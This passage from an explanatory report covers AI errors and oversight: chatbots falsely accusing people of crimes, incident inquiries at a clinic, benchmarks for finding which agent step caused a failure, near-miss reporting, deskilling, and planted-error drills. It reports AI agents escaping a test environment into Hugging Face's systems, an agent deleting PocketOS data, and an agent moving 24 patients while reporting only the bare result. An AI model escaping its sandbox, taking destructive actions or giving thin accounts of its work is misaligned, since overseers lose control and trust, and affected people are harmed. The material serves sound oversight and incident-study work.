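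A promise to do better should wait until somebody has fixed the cause and tested the fix, and even then it should be modest. If the agent reads 30 new handwritten letters without an error, its true error rate on such letters could still be as high as about 10%.

### People who never used the system

Martin Bernklau, a journalist in Germany, looked himself up on Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, in 2024. He entered his name and where he was based, and wanted to know what it would make of his articles. According to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), Copilot described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widowers. Bernklau had spent years reporting on trials, and Copilot attributed the crimes he covered to him. heise's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* reports that Copilot also gave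 out his full address and phone number and, on request, a route to his home.

Telling Copilot that it was wrong would have done little for the next person who asked about Bernklau. The public prosecutor in Tübingen declined to press charges because no real person had written the claims, and The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* adds that Microsoft's terms disclaim liability for the answers. A Bavarian data protection official got Microsoft to promise to delete the claims. "However, that only lasted three days," Bernklau said in an interview that Futurism quotes. Copilot later seemed to block his name altogether, though he said the results had been changing daily for three months. A complete block would also hide his journalism, which he had been looking for.

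A German doctor had more success in court in 2026, according to Schebitz (2026) in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*. Google's AI Mode had described him as a sex offender with a suspended sentence, apparently confusing him with another former senior employee of the university hospital where he had until recently headed a department. The regional court in Aachen issued an interim injunction that bars Google from repeating the claims. This lets a harmed person hold the company responsible, but only after they have discovered the claims, hired a lawyer and persuaded a judge.

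Bernklau and the doctor both found out largely by luck. Bernklau happened to search for himself, and a colleague alerted the doctor. Someone else might lose a job offer and never learn why. A company can't easily notify everyone its chatbot mentions, but it can check the most damaging claims before showing them. The newspaper articles that Google linked as sources didn't contain the doctor's name. A simple program could have detected this and withheld the accusation. When an agent has changed something, it is easier to notify the person affected, because the company can check the log to see whose booking it was. People who read a false claim also need to be told it was false, but the company can tell them only if it keeps a record of who asked, which reduces their privacy.

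A correction also has to last, and one correct answer is weak evidence that it will, because the same question can get a different answer each time. If the company asks about Bernklau 300 times in varied wording and the accusation never appears, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the rule of three. At that rate, 20 out of 2,000 people who look him up would see it. The wording of the tests matters too, since the false story about the doctor appeared when someone searched for his name together with the German word for a suspension from work. The company should repeat the tests after every change to the model or its search index.

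Companies sometimes refuse to correct errors. Wang and colleagues cite a case in which ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure and OpenAI reportedly declined to correct or delete it. An appeals process therefore needs a named person with the authority to change the output, a deadline, written reasons for the decision, and an outside body that can hear a further appeal. The process must also be open to people without an account, and the company should hide a serious accusation while it investigates. The company can't grant every request, because some people will ask it to remove true claims, but it is fair to make it produce a source for the accusation. Bernklau would find it hard to prove that he never escaped from a psychiatric institution, whereas Microsoft can look for a reliable report that he did.

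The member who lost a place on the waiting list needs a different kind of remedy. The agent's user can apologise but has no authority over the list, so whoever runs it has to be able to see the old order, restore the place if it still exists, and otherwise offer the next one that opens.

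## Learning from failures and keeping people able to step in

After giving a person back their place on a waiting list, the organisation has to find out what let the error through and change it, or the agent could remove somebody else next week. It also needs staff who can still do the work themselves, because every handover and manual repair depends on them.

### From an incident to a changed system

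Suppose the clinic investigates the morning when the receptionist typed the 14th instead of the 21st and the agent needlessly moved 24 patients. A good inquiry has five steps.

1. **Preserve the record.** Before anyone restarts the agent or restores the bookings, someone copies the instruction, the agent's log, the model version, its permissions and the screen the receptionist saw. A rollback could erase some of this.
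2. **Reconstruct the sequence.** The receptionist typed the date at 9:00, the texts went out at 9:05, and nobody noticed until noon.
3. **Find the contributing conditions on both sides.** The receptionist was also answering the phone, and the form showed a date without the doctor's hours. The agent never looked at the rota, sent the texts at once and reported only "24 patients rebooked".
4. **Change the design.** The agent now compares the date with the rota and asks about any mismatch, and the texts wait ten minutes.
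5. **Add a test that would catch a recurrence.** On a copy of the bookings, a tester tells the agent to clear a day when the doctor is working. The agent passes only if it asks before moving anyone. In a second test the date is right, and the agent should go ahead without asking, or staff will learn to click past the question.

The clinic reruns both tests whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the booking system.

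An inquiry that concludes "human error" usually stops after step two. The receptionist did slip, but the only remedy is to tell them to be more careful, and careful people still mistype dates. Blaming the model stops the inquiry just as early, because the remedy is to wait for a better model, which wouldn't have prevented this slip.

At Amazon, blaming either the user or the agent would have overlooked the need for peer review, which the company then added. At PocketOS, a token with narrower permissions, a delay before erasure or a separate backup would each have prevented the deletion or made it easy to reverse, whatever the agent did.

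### Finding the step that went wrong

Reconstructing what an agent did takes minutes if it took five actions, but can take weeks if it took thousands. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* that investigators analysed more than 70,000 messages and files, and that each pass found evidence earlier passes had missed.

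Models could do some of the work of diagnosing failures. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) calls this task *automated failure attribution* and introduces a benchmark for it, Who&When, with 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each run, a model has to name the agent responsible and the *decisive* step, the earliest one at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the runs by hand, about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2%.

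Scores have since risen a good deal. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from the user's complaint. If a user objects that the agent used 40 when the configuration file gives 42, the method looks for the step that first assumed 40 and tries to distinguish it from later steps that only reused the number. *ReCast* (2026) trains a model to represent each step so that the faulty one stands out. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) also asked frontier models directly which step was at fault. The table shows how often each approach found the exact step on Who&When.

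| | Short runs (about 9 steps) | Long runs (about 29 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best methods in 2025 | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues, average over five models | 44.0% | 26.9% |
| *ReCast* | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues, best frontier models | 52.4% | 39.3% |

The 14.2% is an average over several settings, so it is lower than the best figure for short runs. The percentages in the bottom row are consistent with a test on only 63 short and 28 long runs, so each long run changes the long-run score by 3.6 points. Better models explain part of the gain, but the strongest model is not reliably the best at this task. With the method of Jiang and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash did best on the short runs and Kimi K3 on the long ones.

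Failures in longer runs are even harder to diagnose. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a collection of 1,140 failures, the agents typically took 48 more steps after the decisive step, and the best method found that step 24.1% of the time. Raj and colleagues argue that a model reading a long log tends to settle on the first plausible cause. When they told Claude Opus 4.8 to challenge its answer and look for evidence it hadn't yet examined, its score rose from 0.471 to 0.608, where 1 is perfect. Just asking it to reconsider raised the score to only 0.479. On short logs, where it had little left to read, the extra questions often led it to abandon a correct answer.

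People can't find the cause of a failure in a log that leaves it out. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the same method identified 17% of decisive steps from the agents' outputs alone and 30% when the log also included each agent's inputs and the system's setup. Reasons are more easily lost than actions are. Luthra and colleagues cite an attempt to work out from microscope logs why operators had made their choices, which could not be fully determined from the logs. The clinic should therefore save what the agent read as well as what it did, and ask the receptionist the same day what they were trying to do.

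The benchmarks' labels are open to dispute. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. Zhang and colleagues define the decisive step in a way that picks out the invention. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the run could still have been saved until the checker missed the error. A designer would want to fix both, so naming a single culprit is a poor place to end an inquiry, even when everyone agrees on which one it is.

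A high score can also come from the way people wrote the labels. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a rule that always blames the last step, without reading the run. On their runs it was right 67% to 96% of the time, because most of the agents had given up early and the labels place such a failure at the point where the agent gave up. Replaying the run could confirm which step put success out of reach in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%).

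*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that reading a finished transcript can't separate a cause from something that merely happened alongside it. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, therefore test each diagnosis by acting on it. They restore a simulated back office to the moment before the suspect step, put in the corrected action, and let the same agent carry on, five times over. Then they do the same with the original action, since an agent may succeed on a second try anyway. The score is

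$$\text{causal repair} = \text{success rate with the correction} - \text{success rate with the original action}$$

Canale and Soulis tested 13 frontier models on diagnosing 62 failures from finished runs. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 percentage points, but no difference between any two models was large enough to rank them safely. The researchers also had five models watch runs as they happened, with one chance each to step in. GPT-6.1 Sol did worst at this, despite being among the best at diagnosing finished runs, so a company shouldn't choose a live monitor based on how well it diagnoses failures afterward.

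An AI's diagnosis is good enough for investigators to use in deciding where to look first. They can then replay the run on a copy of the data before they change anything. Often they don't need to find the exact step that went wrong, because a later barrier stops the failure wherever it began. For example, the clinic's rota check catches a wrong date whether the receptionist or the agent made the mistake.

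### Reporting the near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood what an approach clearance allowed them to do. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to share such warnings. NASA runs it instead of the aviation regulator, which can punish pilots. Public databases of AI incidents work very differently.

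| | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Public AI incident databases |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the facts | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics who were there | Mostly journalists |
| What gets in | Near misses and unsafe conditions, including minor ones | Mostly cases that caused harm or public controversy |
| Protection for the reporter | NASA removes names, and the regulator usually waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days | None comparable |
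| Detail | The reporter's own account, which analysts can follow up by phone | What the press found out, which seldom includes what the user could see or stop |

Neither kind of record shows how often something happens, because people choose what to report. But aviation records can include a near miss that only the crew knows about. The false intelligence report about a Chinese ship was also a near miss, and the public knows about it because someone told CNN.

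The AI databases also miss much of what does become public. Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title and found 20 in one database and 16 in the other, with only six in both. If the databases collected independently, that overlap would suggest a total of about 53 such incidents (20 × 16 ÷ 6), with about 23 in neither database. But because both rely on the press, they tend to pick up the same famous cases, so the true number is probably higher.

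California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a death or injury from losing control of a model, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Starting 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. Neither law is aimed at near misses, such as a receptionist catching a wrong date just before the texts go out.

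An organisation can collect those itself. The clinic needs a form that takes a minute to fill in, someone other than the line manager to read it, and a promise not to punish honest mistakes. Staff who see the rota check appear a week after they reported a wrong date have a reason to report the next mistake.

### Does using AI wear skill away?

Bainbridge expected operators who only stand by to lose the skill they need to take over. The best-known evidence from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting polyps in late 2021. They compared only examinations done without the software, from the three months before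 its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

The study compares two periods, so anything else that changed between them could explain the drop. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. The drop remained after adjustment for age and sex (odds ratio 0.69). But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that other differences may remain and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the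 doctors may just have been busier. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed per examination.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

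| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for patients and other factors, the inexperienced doctors were no better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced group, the confidence interval still allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the trial doesn't flatly contradict the Polish result. The AI also didn't help the experienced doctors find more polyps. If they paid it little attention, they would have had little chance to become dependent on it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of only six doctors, found that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost clinical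 skill only in the Polish study.

Even a real loss of skill could be worth accepting. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without, a gain of 8 points. A hospital whose software almost never fails would then find more adenomas overall, despite the loss. But Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors in the "without" groups may already have lost some skill through using AI. If they had lost 6 points, the AI's true benefit over doctors who had never used it would be only 2 points. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without examining each trial's design.

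Similarly, a programmer who never learned how the code works will struggle to repair it when the agent can't. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which professional software engineers learned an unfamiliar code library. Those who had AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and weren't significantly faster. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own program immediately afterwards, compared with 48% of those who used it. In a later test, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line. However, the students without AI had spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, and forgetting a line is weaker evidence than being unable to fix it.

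Other experiments point the opposite way. Contractor and Reyes, whose 2026 study the same paper describes, gave some of 211 people an AI assistant and then tested everyone without it under supervision. The group that had the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher. The gains came mainly from people who asked it to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once it was gone. Shen and Tamkin saw a similar split in their screen recordings. In both studies people chose how to use the AI, so the keener learners may simply have asked more questions. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) found that beginners who had used a code generator did about as well without it as those who never had one.

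Together, the studies suggest that AI use is most likely to erode skill when the AI does the part of the work that people learn from. They don't show that AI use always erodes skill.

### What keeps people ready

Regular work without the AI may not be enough to prevent people from losing skill. In the Polish study, centres switched the software on and off by date and did 47% of the 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period without it. Detection in those examinations still fell. If AI caused the fall, working without it almost half the time didn't prevent it. Working without AI also means losing whatever benefit it would have added. At the 8-point gain from the pooled trials, doing one colonoscopy in ten without AI would mean missing adenomas in about 0.8 more patients per hundred.

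Some parts of the work need more practice than others. In 2014, the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even though many rarely practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. For the clinic, this suggests that a receptionist gains little from typing bookings by hand, and should instead sometimes read a set of referral letters and decide who can wait.

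*Simulator drills* let people practise failures that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. Their weakness, as in the takeover studies, is that everyone knows what is coming. In an earlier study, Casner's team gave 18 airline pilots emergencies such as an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded well when an emergency was presented as it had been in training, but much less consistently when it came as a surprise. A useful drill is therefore unannounced and varies the fault. The clinic could switch its agent off for an hour twice a year and have four receptionists rebook a day's patients on a copy of the system. The drills would take eight hours of staff time a year and show whether the receptionists can rebook patients without the agent.

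Staff can also train on the AI's typical errors, using examples from the organisation's own incident reports. In a 2008 laboratory experiment, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey let some of their 24 participants experience a diagnostic aid's failures during training. Those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly, but some still followed it when it was wrong. The 20-hour course for doctors in Pakistan didn't prevent this either. Such training also goes out of date quickly, because a new model makes different errors.

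*Planted errors* are meant to keep people looking when real errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. To counter this problem, airports add images of guns and knives to the X-rays of real bags and tell screeners at once whether they caught the fake. There is little public evidence of how much this improves the detection of real weapons, which are too rare to count easily. In the laboratory, Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards.

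The same experiments showed that people who see few targets can still recognise them but become more willing to answer "nothing there". Frequent targets reverse this shift, so people miss fewer targets but raise more false alarms. In the failure-rate formula, the attentive reviewer checks 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are wrong, and prevents 54 failures while spoiling 99 good outputs. Suppose planted errors halve the reviewer's miss rate to 20% but raise wrong overrides from 1% to 1.5%. The reviewer then prevents 72 failures and spoils about 149 good outputs. This is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least nearly three times as bad as a wrong override, which is obviously true when screening suitcases for bombs but probably not when checking text for clumsy wording.

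Adding 20 planted errors to every 1,000 outputs adds an hour to 50 hours of checking, at three minutes per output. This gives the organisation a running estimate of the miss rate, *m*, which is otherwise hard to measure. If a reviewer misses 20 of 80 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 17% and 35%, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as the AI's real ones. Anthropic's swapped commands worked this way. The system also has to remove every planted error before it takes effect, including those the reviewer missed, or the clinic will move a real patient to the wrong date.
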